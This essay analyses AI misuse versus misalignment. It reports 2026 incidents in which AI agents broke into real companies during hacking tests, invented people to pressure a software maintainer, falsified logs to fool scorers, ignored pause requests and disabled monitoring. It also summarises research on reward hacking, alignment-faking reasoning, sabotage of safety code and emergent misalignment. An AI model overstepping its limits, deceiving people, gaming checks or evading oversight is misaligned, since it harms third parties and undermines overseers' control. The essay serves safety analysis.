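After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic searched its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six, or about one in 23,500, in which a Claude model had broken into real systems. Those systems belonged to three organizations.

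In all six runs, Claude had to retrieve hidden data from a fictional target. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, had built the exercises. The instructions said that everything was a simulation with no internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

Three models were involved, and they responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target, extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, it eventually concluded in its reasoning that the company was real, and it kept going. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers, and it used credentials from one of them, which belonged to a security company, to get further into that company's systems. Early on,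 it reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, but it then decided that it must still be in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The third model, an unreleased research version, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the company had nothing to do with the exercise.

Anthropic regards these incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. That seems mostly right for the research model, which had false information and behaved better once it had better information, so most of what it did was a mistake in Shah and colleagues' sense. Mythos 5 is a more doubtful case, because it had the right answer and reasoned its way out of it, and Anthropic says the model went too far regardless of what it believed. The description fits Opus 4.7 least well.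 Anthropic says that models that recognized a real system and carried on did so because they assumed it was part of the challenge, but its detailed account mentions such reasoning in only two of Opus 4.7's four runs.

The same faulty setup affected two more developers. *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model exploited a real website with the same name as its fictional target. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 broke into an outside company's service, according to *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* (Griffin and Metz). Meta found out only when Irregular told it. The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* mentions a report that the model also altered the company's internal environment. Irregular says that the model neither escaped from a secure environment nor did anything sophisticated.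 These two cases are little evidence of what the systems were pursuing, because a model that believes its target is fictional may attack a real one without intending real harm.

### The government's own test

Fewer misunderstandings contributed to the incidents in AISI's tests. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters to see the models' full abilities. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on simulated networks in July 2026. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations.

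In the most serious sequence, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure a maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21 percent). GPT-5.6 Sol overreached in one of its 35 runs. These rates are rough because the runs weren't independent. Later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

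Part of the explanation is again that the task looked impossible, because a faulty prompt led some agents to conclude that no permitted solution existed. But AISI says that other agents overreached even though they had the instructions they needed. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people, because AISI hadn't thought that models with alignment training would need that instruction. AISI doesn't yet know when the agents treated their targets as real in their reasoning, and describes the evidence as mixed.

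California alleges in a lawsuit against OpenAI that the company's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The table lists this case as an allegation.

| Operator and system | Task | What the system did | Known harm | Who established the facts | Best rival explanation |
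|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Retrieve a flag by using a specified software flaw | Broke into Hugging Face and part of OpenAI | Loss of credentials and limited private data; dozens of servers affected | OpenAI; Wijk and colleagues for the agents' behavior | Safeguards reduced on purpose, impossible tasks, missed warnings |
| Anthropic: Opus 4.7 | Retrieve a flag from a fictional company | Attacked a real company of the same name | Loss of credentials; access to several hundred database rows | Anthropic, with Irregular | Misconfigured test |
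| Anthropic: Mythos 5 | Retrieve a flag from a fictional company | Published a malicious software package | Package ran on 15 computers; intrusion at a security company | Anthropic, with Irregular | Misconfigured test and a false belief that it was a simulation |
| Anthropic: internal research model | Retrieve a flag from a fictional company | Broke into one company, then stopped | One compromised application | Anthropic, with Irregular | Misconfigured test |
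| OpenAI: models in Irregular's test | Retrieve a flag from a fictional target | Exploited a real website of the same name | One compromised website | OpenAI | Misconfigured test |
| Meta: Muse Spark 1.1 | Hacking exercise | Broke into an outside service | Reported changes to a company's internal environment | Meta and Irregular | Misconfigured test |
| AISI: Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Solve a simulated network attack | 19 unsanctioned actions against real targets | None found | AISI | Open internet and disabled filters, both on purpose; faulty prompts |
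| OpenAI: unnamed models | Unclear | Allegedly accessed Australian government data | Unclear | Allegation by California, no court finding | Negligent testing |

In nearly every row, the main account comes from the organization that ran the system. That probably makes the admissions believable, since few companies would invent a break-in by their own product, but it is also a reason for more caution about their explanations of the cause.

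### Was it negligence?

No criminals were involved in these cases, and none of the operators wanted the outcome, so keeping criminals away from the models wouldn't have prevented any of them. A defender of the plan can reply that some of these operators were careless, and that "responsible hands" should also mean competent ones.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't grasp what this meant. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. It also found that the instructions and software around the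 public version of ChatGPT can make such attacks more than 100 times less likely.

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI for unfair business practices and for creating a public nuisance. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes him dismissing "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI and reports that he blames a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (NPR, 2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had disclosed publicly. The state also accuses the company of obstructing its investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up. IBTimes UK points out that the figure is OpenAI's own count of times it lost control, not a count of confirmed cyberattacks. No court has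 ruled on any of these claims.

The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 cases as one violation, the two OpenAI entities named in the suit would owe $200,000 each, or $400,000 in all, a small sum for OpenAI. The other demands matter more. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky practices.

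OpenAI answers that the suit seems to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesman told the Associated Press that the company takes misalignment seriously, has published detailed technical and independent reports, and has strengthened its safeguards. He said the company will keep working with the attorney general on industry-wide standards.

Whether or not this succeeds as a legal defense, it is a striking thing for a developer to say about the fourth premise. If every leading lab has the problem, replacing a careless lab with a careful one won't remove it. Bonta's version is more favorable to the plan, since a company can change its culture. But he also says in his complaint that OpenAI's models cheat on tasks, ignore instructions and try to deceive the systems that monitor them. Negligence can explain why nobody stopped the agents, but not why they were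 attacking Hugging Face. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company itself concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had.

The hundredfold improvement greatly reduces the risk for ordinary users, but the remaining risk grows with the number of agents. Suppose, with invented figures, that one agent in ten would attack an outside system under test conditions and one in 1,000 would do so with the public safeguards. A user with one agent would face little risk, but a company running 1,200 should still expect about one attack.

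### Overreach, not rebellion

The evidence doesn't support seeing the Hugging Face agents as the beginning of an uprising. Anthropic saw no sign that any of its models was pursuing a goal of its own, and AISI thinks that its agents acted as they did to complete the task it had set. Summarizing the METR and Redwood investigation, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions, but the investigators found only small trials of this, and the agents' stated purpose was to fool the scorer. A false record can still mislead a human reader, whether or not anyone intended it to.

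Some of the behavior fits the argument that power is useful for almost any goal. OpenAI describes agents that set aside their own tasks and began collecting credentials, access and information because these might be useful to the group. Others risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the rest. But the group was not very coherent. Its members got in one another's way, ignored requests to pause, and spent days on an attack that couldn't improve their scores. They acquired power as a means to something else, as the argument predicts, but their goal was a better score on a test. The cases don't show that any system has a lasting goal that would set it against people.

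Nearly all of the documented cases come from tests that asked for hacking. An agent told to attack one computer has to stray much less from its task to attack the wrong one than an agent told to book a flight would, so the tests are weak evidence of how often agents overreach in ordinary work. There is some evidence from outside such tests. According to the Associated Press, the California complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents the company uses internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

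None of the incidents came close to a catastrophe, and the victims could change their passwords and rebuild their servers. OpenAI calls the July break-in a "warning shot" and worries that more capable systems might behave the same way. Whether the harm grows with capability depends on whether developers correct this tendency faster than they make the systems more capable. The next evidence on that came soon afterwards.

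In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorized to do in internal tests. OpenAI had been working harder on this problem since the summer, which suggests that it is hard to fix. Having a responsible operator helped somewhat, since OpenAI looked for the fault and gave up a launch when it found it. But shelving a release protects only the public, and only from that model as a product. The main model in the Hugging Face case was never going to be released, and it caused the trouble from inside the company.

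### An experiment on learned cheating

Nobody can rerun a real incident without its suspected cause, but a controlled experiment can do something similar. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of what else a model learns when it learns to cheat.

The researchers started with a model that had finished only the first stage of training, on text. They gave it documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it to score well on real tasks from Anthropic's training program, choosing ones where the cheats would work. As expected, the model learned to cheat. At about the same point in training, its results on a set of misalignment tests got sharply worse, although nothing in the training had rewarded the behavior those tests measure.

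When the researchers asked the model about its goals, about half of its responses contained reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding those goals. When they had it work on code for a safety research project meant to detect cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 percent of attempts. If the attempts were independent, the model would have about a 72 percent chance of attempting sabotage at least once in ten such jobs.

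The researchers gave the model standard safety training based on ordinary conversations. Afterwards it behaved well in conversations but remained misaligned when it worked as an agent, so a developer that tested it only by chatting with it would have thought the problem was solved. More varied safety training helped, and so did preventing the cheating.

One surprising remedy, which the researchers call *inoculation prompting*, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated in more than 99 percent of cases, but the broader misalignment fell by 75 to 90 percent. Their explanation is that a model trained on human writing learns to associate cheating with other bad behavior, so rewarding cheating encourages the rest, and that permission breaks this association. Anthropic said it had begun using the method to train Claude.

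The researchers made cheating unusually likely by giving the model ideas for how to cheat and choosing tasks that allowed it, so their percentages aren't estimates for commercial models. But the experiment shows that misalignment can spread from a narrow fault in the scoring to behavior that no operator asked for and that the scoring didn't reward. Safety researchers did the training, and no malicious operator was involved.

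OpenAI's investigation provides a rough real-world comparison. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main Hugging Face model, and that the training had reinforced it. It thinks this may have made the model more inclined to do similar things in the July test. That explanation is plausible but unconfirmed without a version of the model that hadn't learned to cheat for comparison. The behavior also seems to have spread less broadly than in Anthropic's experiment. The July agents moved from small cheats to very ambitious ones, but their misbehavior was still mostly cheating.

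Inoculation prompting probably wouldn't have been enough to protect Hugging Face, because it is designed to keep cheating from turning into something worse and doesn't stop the cheating itself. An agent with no ill will can still break into a stranger's servers to pass a test. OpenAI is therefore also changing its rewards so that a model earns credit for reporting that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping.

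## How reducing one danger changes the other

An engineer who spends a week improving customer screening can't spend the same week finding out why agents cheat on tests. A legislature with time for one AI law faces a similar choice. How to divide the effort depends on how large each danger is and whether work against one increases or reduces the other.

Suppose, for illustration, that advanced AI carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe from misuse and an independent 30 percent risk of catastrophe from misalignment. The chance of avoiding both is then 0.9 × 0.7, or 63 percent. Ending misuse alone would raise it to 70 percent, and ending misalignment alone would raise it to 90 percent. If the two percentages were swapped, ending misuse would raise it more.

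| | Misuse 10%, misalignment 30% | Misuse 30%, misalignment 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither problem solved | 63% | 63% |
| Misuse ended | 70% | 90% |
| Misalignment ended | 90% | 70% |
| Misalignment ended, but misuse risk 15 points higher | 75% | 55% |

In the last row, the two risks are no longer assumed to be independent. A system that reliably does what its operator wants is also more useful to a bad operator, so solving alignment might raise the risk of misuse. Solving alignment is still the best single step if misalignment was the larger risk to begin with, since 75 percent is better than 70, but it leaves the world worse off than doing nothing if misuse was the larger risk. People who think misuse is the main danger therefore have a reason to worry about progress on alignment, as well as a reason to make it the second priority.

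Real projects reduce risks by a few percentage points at a time. With the first set of figures, cutting misalignment by one point adds 0.9 points to the chance of avoiding both catastrophes, and cutting misuse by one point adds 0.7. That difference is small enough for cost to outweigh it. The difference becomes much larger when one danger is very hard to survive. If the chances of surviving two dangers are 10 and 50 percent, adding 5 points to the first raises the chance of surviving both to 7.5 percent, while adding 20 points to the second raises it only to 7 percent. People seem to find this unintuitive. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) found that participants who divided a budget among several such risks gave too little to the ones humanity was least likely to survive.

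Some people would prioritize misuse because they expect it to come first. *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk* responds to a funder's estimate of a 15 percent chance that humanity would lose control of human-level AI, with catastrophic results. It points out that the estimate applies only if humanity first survives people's deliberate use of weaker systems. If the chance of surviving that were 60 percent, for example, loss of control would account for 9 percentage points of the total risk and misuse for 40. But misuse dominates here because the example assumes such a large risk from it, not because it comes first. The chance of surviving both dangers is the same in either order. One commenter also doubts that weaker systems could do harm on that scale.

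The order would matter more if a solution to misuse carried over to misalignment. The essay argues that it would, because an AI that refuses a cunning adversary's orders to do harm would almost certainly not do harm that nobody ordered. Another commenter replies that a system must be safe no matter who commands it before it can withstand an adversary, so the essay has the requirements backwards. The Hugging Face break-in supports the commenter, because many of the agents described the attack as unethical but carried on, even though no adversary had ordered it. However, OpenAI was running them with reduced safeguards.

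### The alignment dilemma

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a misaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI) may take control from humanity, but that the people an aligned AGI serves may use it to take control themselves. They call this the AGI alignment dilemma. They define AGI as AI that surpasses humans at virtually every kind of thinking.

Both halves assume the system is powerful enough to dominate humanity. Anyone who accepts that a misaligned AGI could do this by itself should also accept that an obedient one could do it for its operator. The second half also assumes alignment works fairly well, because a would-be dictator can't carry out a long plan with a system that keeps pursuing something else.

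Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't consider the dilemma inescapable, because alignment comes in degrees. A system might be aligned well enough that it doesn't seize power, but not well enough for anyone to use it to carry out an elaborate plot. But partial alignment could also combine the two dangers. A very powerful system might faithfully follow one terrible instruction, which could be enough to cause a catastrophe, and still be likely to take control later.

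The risks of misuse and misalignment also depend on whether a system's goals change when its operator's do. Suppose a minister has an AI run the national power grid and later decides to cut off a rebellious province. A dynamically aligned system adopts the new goal and helps. A statically aligned one may keep supplying the province, but it may also keep following the original instructions after the minister discovers they were dangerous. Static alignment therefore carries less risk of misuse than dynamic alignment but more risk of misalignment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung leave open which kind current methods produce. Training a model to follow any instruction seems closer to dynamic alignment, while fitting it to a fixed set of preferences seems closer to static.

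The choice of alignment target could, in theory, also reduce the danger of misuse. A system that serves a small group may ignore everyone else's interests. If the target included every being whose interests count morally, nobody would be left outside it to exploit. Democratic oversight of a system's goals would be a modest step in this direction. But whoever can retrain the system can replace the target, so even the people it originally served are not safe.

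### Why alignment methods can help a bad operator

For this reason, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think the tradeoff may be worse in practice than in theory. One method they consider is the usual training on raters' scores, where the raters can be people or, in constitutional AI, another model that applies written principles. Another current method is *representation engineering*, in which researchers change a model's internal activity directly, for example by strengthening a pattern associated with honesty. Both methods can push a model toward good or bad behavior. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", which introduced constitutional AI, acknowledges that the method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

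Developers usually train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but only the training for harmlessness works against misuse. A model that is truthful and follows instructions well is more useful to both pharmacists and poisoners. Millière argues in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* that attackers exploit conflicts among these three aims, and that present training gives models only shallow habits of behavior. If so, the training makes a model reliably useful without making its refusals as reliable.

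How much each method helps a bad operator depends on the access it requires. Anyone who can use a chatbot can try to get past its refusals. Retraining a model requires at least a service that permits fine-tuning, and representation engineering requires access to the model's internal activity, which normally means having the weights. Restricting access can therefore considerably reduce the misuse risk that better alignment creates, but it does not stop misuse by the developer's own staff or by a government that can give them orders.

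The general argument is that catastrophic misuse would be extremely hard without any alignment, because nobody could make the system behave predictably. This seems correct, but it doesn't show that developers should stop working on alignment. A company can't sell a model that doesn't follow its customers' instructions, so developers will work on helpfulness whatever safety researchers do. The practical question is therefore which further research to encourage. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusions speculative and say that alignment methods may be worth using even if they always increase the risk of misuse.

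They favor research that doesn't give operators finer control, such as work on robustness and AI control. Robustness means keeping a system's behavior stable when it meets unusual or hostile requests. AI control aims to keep a system from doing serious harm even if it is trying to. However, a perfectly robust system with the wrong goal would be very hard to redirect. They are more optimistic about social measures such as slowing competitive races, requiring outside assessments, making developers liable for harm and checking the identity of customers who rent computing power. These can reduce one risk without raising the other, and several reduce both.

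### Would easier alignment make the world less safe?

Yum's *Language Agents and Malevolent Design* (2024) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It responds to *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* (2023), in which Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued that alignment is much easier for *language agents*. These agents are built around a language model and store their goals, plans and observations as ordinary sentences. An operator can ask one to organize a party without inventing a score for how good a party is, and can read its plans before it acts. The agent can also use common sense, so if it has to open chests, it should collect only as many keys as it needs, unlike the agent in Langosco and colleagues' game.

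Yum grants all this for the sake of argument, but argues that if language agents make it easier to align AI with human intentions, they also make it easier to align AI with harmful ones. People will therefore build more harmful systems, and the overall effect is probably bad. Even the belief that alignment has become easy could lead people to build such systems. A group that wanted to make a biological weapon with AI might have held back for fear of errors, but being able to read the AI's plans would reassure it.

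The step from "more harmful systems" to "bad overall" needs the most support, and Yum admits that his arguments for it are speculative. A biological weapon could end humanity permanently, while no benefit of AI lasts forever by itself. Hospitals and honest companies spend years on tests and approvals that criminals skip. Doing damage is also generally easier than keeping something good going.

He considers and rejects limiting language agents to responsible users. Developers have a poor record of keeping algorithms secret, and hackers regularly get into software projects. Nobody can reliably tell who will stay trustworthy, since bad actors pretend to be responsible to gain access, and responsible people can become corrupt or be wrong. A careful group might also deploy a system for a client that only looks legitimate. These doubts apply to the plan's second and third premises, though a barrier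 that eventually fails can still provide several useful months.

In *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, a reply to Yum, Kirk-Giannini shares the concern about misuse but objects to Yum's comparison. Yum lists good and bad things that aligned AI could do and asks whether the good outweighs the bad. Kirk-Giannini says the right test is whether the world is more likely to be safe with an alignment strategy than without one, given that AI research will continue either way. Better cancer detection and more surveillance would mostly come from progress in computer vision, whether or not anyone solves alignment, so they shouldn't count for or against alignment. Yum's list also leaves out a misalignment catastrophe, the main thing an alignment strategy is supposed to prevent.

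Elsewhere, Yum says that misaligned systems often fail harmlessly. His examples include a program meant to write Christmas carols that produced nonsense, and a virtual assistant that talked unhelpfully about where to find cheese. Kirk-Giannini answers that people who fear a misalignment catastrophe are thinking of advanced agents that behave in unintended but competent ways. The incidents of summer 2026 support Kirk-Giannini on this point. Organizing hundreds of participants and breaking into a company's servers takes competence, even if the damage in that case was limited.

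Kirk-Giannini has the better method, but it doesn't settle the dispute. If the risk of misuse is 10 percent and the risk of misalignment is 30 percent, solving alignment would do net harm only if it raised the risk of misuse above 37 percent, an increase of more than 27 points. If the two risks are reversed, an increase of just over 7 points would be enough. Neither philosopher estimates these risks, and a reader who finds either philosopher obviously right has probably assumed some numbers.

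By the same arithmetic, preventing misuse becomes more valuable as alignment work succeeds, which is a reason to work on both problems. With the first set of figures, ending misuse adds 7 percentage points to the chance of a safe outcome while alignment remains unsolved. If someone solves alignment and the risk of misuse rises to 25 percent, ending misuse adds 25 points.

### A system that obeys or one that can refuse

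Developers have to decide what a system should do when the person in charge asks for something terrible. A *corrigible* system lets people correct it, and *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) explores systems with no other goal. In one scenario, someone tells an agent to draw cats. The agent obeys because commands are part of that person's power to correct it, and ignoring even one would reduce that power. In another, an agent checks whether a nail can be put back in case the person wants it there. Such a system may make many mistakes, but people can fix them.

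Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that people who can correct a system can also repurpose it for something catastrophic. An alternative is to let the system refuse based on its own values. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) explores this approach and treats well-judged refusal as a form of cooperation. It also discusses HAL, the fictional spaceship computer that overrode human instructions and endangered its crew because it had to reconcile obedience with keeping the mission secret. HAL illustrates why a system's ability to refuse orders does not protect people if its priorities are wrong.

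| Situation | System that obeys | System that can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Decent operator, sound training | Does the work and accepts corrections | Does the work, with some needless refusals |
| Malicious operator, sound training | Carries out the harm | Declines |
| Decent operator, flawed training | Operator can repair it, if it learned to obey properly | May resist the repair |

Obedience therefore looks attractive to people who plan to keep AI in responsible hands, since they assume that the first and third rows cover nearly every case. But operators change, and someone who expects training to succeed but fears bad rulers should prefer the system that can refuse orders.

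One compromise is a system that refuses to take part in an atrocity but never resists being switched off or retrained. This design protects people from an ordinary user who gives a bad order, and still lets developers fix the system's mistakes. It doesn't protect people from whoever controls the training, so a developer that chooses this design should require two independent institutions to approve any change to what the system will refuse.

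Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung say that a very capable agent determined to resist misuse would probably succeed, and they suggest studying whether a system's tendency to preserve its goals could help it do so. They also expect commercial pressure to discourage such resistance, because few customers want an assistant that resists instructions. But a system can defend mistaken values just as firmly as good ones. Until developers have much better ways to check a system's values, it seems safer to give priority to keeping the system correctable, provided that no single person controls the corrections.

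### When misuse produces misalignment

Retraining a model for a bad purpose can also have effects that the person doing it didn't want. In 2025, Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on a narrow task, writing code with deliberate security flaws. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model began to give "stereotypically malicious" answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

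Suppose a criminal trains a stolen or downloaded model to put flaws into other people's software. He wants only this behavior, but the model may also start giving malicious advice to him, his accomplices and anyone he passes it to. The training is misuse, and it would also have caused misalignment, because no operator asked for the malicious advice.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect with several other kinds of training data and in reasoning models trained using scores for their answers. It also appeared in models that had never had safety training, so weakened refusals can't be the only cause. They compared the models' internal activity before and after the harmful training and found patterns they call misaligned personas. A "toxic persona" pattern had the most influence, and its strength could predict whether a model would misbehave. A plausible explanation is that a model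 learns to imitate many characters from human writing, and rewarding one kind of bad behavior strengthens the villainous ones. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the training also weakens the model's ability to keep its characters distinct.

Later work shows that the effect has limits. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the misalignment was broad but much worse on some questions than on others. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reported misalignment rates of up to 62 percent in well-behaved models after strengthening single patterns in them, and traced these patterns to web documents about villains and domination. Training on those documents didn't reliably cause misalignment, but training on artificial instructions and answers with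 the same content did.

The damage can be easy to repair. Wang and colleagues restored alignment with a few hundred harmless examples. A responsible developer who notices the problem can do the same, while a criminal may not notice or care. If the side effects got in his way, he could use the same repair to get a more dependable tool. This is a small example of Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's tradeoff.

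The experiments also complicate Yum's argument, which assumes that a method for aligning AI with people's intentions will work about as well for harmful intentions as for good ones. Emergent misalignment suggests that it may be harder to train a system for a narrow harmful purpose without making it misbehave in other ways, so a bad operator could end up with a system that is dangerous but unreliable. That unreliability would somewhat hinder careful plots, but the system could still harm anyone else who encounters it.

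Restricting access to weights and fine-tuning would prevent many outsiders from causing this kind of damage, but it wouldn't have prevented the similar result in Anthropic's experiment on learned cheating, where the company's own researchers trained the model.

### What restriction does to alignment work

Restriction can help alignment research by reducing the number of careless builders, which eases the pressure on careful ones to skip tests. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect that less racing would reduce both misuse and misalignment. The benefit depends on who remains, because four companies racing one another still have little time for tests, even if their security is very good.

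Keeping the weights on the developer's servers also makes mistakes easier to fix. If researchers discover that a model behaves badly in some unusual situation, the developer can retrain it, add monitoring or withdraw it that day. If a million people have downloaded the model, the developer can publish a better version and ask them to switch, but some will keep the old copy because it works well enough for them or because they like the flaw.

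The main drawback is that fewer outsiders can examine the model. Vetter and colleagues needed to measure and alter activity inside their models, which an ordinary chat service doesn't allow, so they worked with four open-weight models. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that open models are especially useful to independent researchers with little money. If each outside group that studies a model has an independent 5 percent chance of finding a particular flaw, forty groups together would have about an 87 percent chance of finding it, and four groups about 19 percent. Researchers can study smaller open models in the meantime, but some flaws may appear only in the most capable systems.

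Secrecy also slows the spread of good ideas. When Anthropic published its finding that telling a model it may cheat can limit the wider damage from cheating, other developers could try the method. A company under very strict security rules might have kept the experiment private, partly because a description of what goes wrong in training can reveal how the training works. Rivals would then have to discover the problem themselves, perhaps after deploying a system that had it.

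A developer can reduce these drawbacks by letting outside researchers study the weights on its premises and publish their safety results, without releasing the model. Most current agreements offer less access than this. Even METR's unusually broad access at Anthropic excludes details of the models' architecture. A few approved researchers can't fully replace a large community in which anyone can pursue an unusual idea, but they can study the models that matter most.

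Restriction may also make people feel safer than they are. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung worry that alignment methods that work only some of the time could create a false impression of safety, and restricting access can do the same. For example, if restriction cut the risk of misuse from 10 percent to 2 percent and the risk of misalignment stayed at 30 percent, the chance of avoiding both would rise from 63 to about 69 percent. If the developer also used the extra time to cut the risk of misalignment to 20 percent, the chance would rise to about 78 percent. But if managers relaxed and ran fewer tests, and the risk of misalignment rose to 36 percent, the chance would fall slightly below the original 63 percent.

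### Disasters that take both

The calculations so far treat misuse and misalignment as separate causes, either of which could alone lead to disaster. Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, describes a disaster that requires both a willing human and a misaligned system.

Bob owns a business and is thinking of buying an AI that plans business strategy, which would make the difference between thriving and struggling. He suspects that if everyone buys such systems, the systems will control everything within several hundred years. He buys one anyway, much as businesses run gas vehicles even when the people involved expect climate change to become a catastrophe in the distant future. The AI systems make their owners money while slowly gathering resources and influence. Their real goal is for certain businesses to succeed nominally, and they eventually devote the whole universe to thriving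 twenty-first-century companies, leaving nothing else of value.

Grace asks whether this is misuse, misalignment or accident. The AI systems' values win, but only because people like Bob knowingly accept the bargain. The technology's makers or legislators may also have made a mistake by letting Bob make this decision. She thinks this is a natural way for an economy to destroy the future, not a strange exception.

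Bob would pass any customer screening because he pays his bills, has no criminal plans and wants his business to do well. He doesn't intend the distant harm, so "misuser" doesn't quite fit, but he isn't innocent in the way the honest director at the food wholesaler was. If a million similar businesses buy the systems, Bob would lose his livelihood by refusing and would reduce the number of buyers by only one in a million.

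When a disaster needs two causes, removing either one prevents it. Bob's AI would be harmless if it helped his business without gathering power for anything else. Alternatively, a law could bar businesses from buying systems that haven't passed certain tests. Persuading buyers one at a time is much less promising, because each buyer benefits right away and almost all of the harm falls on other people.

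*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) discusses the related claim that human failings are the real problem, and that people should work on correcting them instead of studying AI doomsday scenarios. The paper says that human failings are necessary for some AI catastrophes but probably not for all, and that specific measures against them may require a good understanding of those scenarios. For example, nobody could write a sensible law for Bob's purchase without knowing how a profitable system might gradually accumulate power, which is a question about misalignment.

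### Questions to put to a plan

Anyone judging a plan to restrict access to advanced AI can ask its sponsors the following questions. Changing the plan can fix some of the problems their answers reveal, but if the sponsors can't say what goals the system itself pursues, the plan protects only against human misuse.

| Question | Answer that would count against the plan |
|---|---|
| Which catastrophe would restriction prevent, and could attackers cause it with models they can already download? | The sponsors name no specific harm, or the necessary capability is already public. |
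| How long will the restriction last, and who will do what in that time? | The plan assumes that it will last indefinitely, or assigns nobody to build defenses. |
| Who can change what the system will refuse to do? | One executive or official can do so without anyone else's agreement. |
| Whom does the system obey, and what happens when that person gives a terrible order? | It obeys whoever is in charge, and the sponsors rely on that person's character. |
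| What shows that the system does what its operators mean when they can't check its work? | The operators are trustworthy, or the system behaves well in conversation. |
| Who outside the organization can examine the model and publish bad news? | Only examiners whom the developer can dismiss or silence. |
| Will the developer use the time it gains to test more and move more slowly? | Restriction makes faster development safe. |
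| What result would make the developer stop, and who could enforce that? | No result would, or the developer alone decides. |
| What prevents harm from customers like Bob, who intend none? | The developer screens its customers. |
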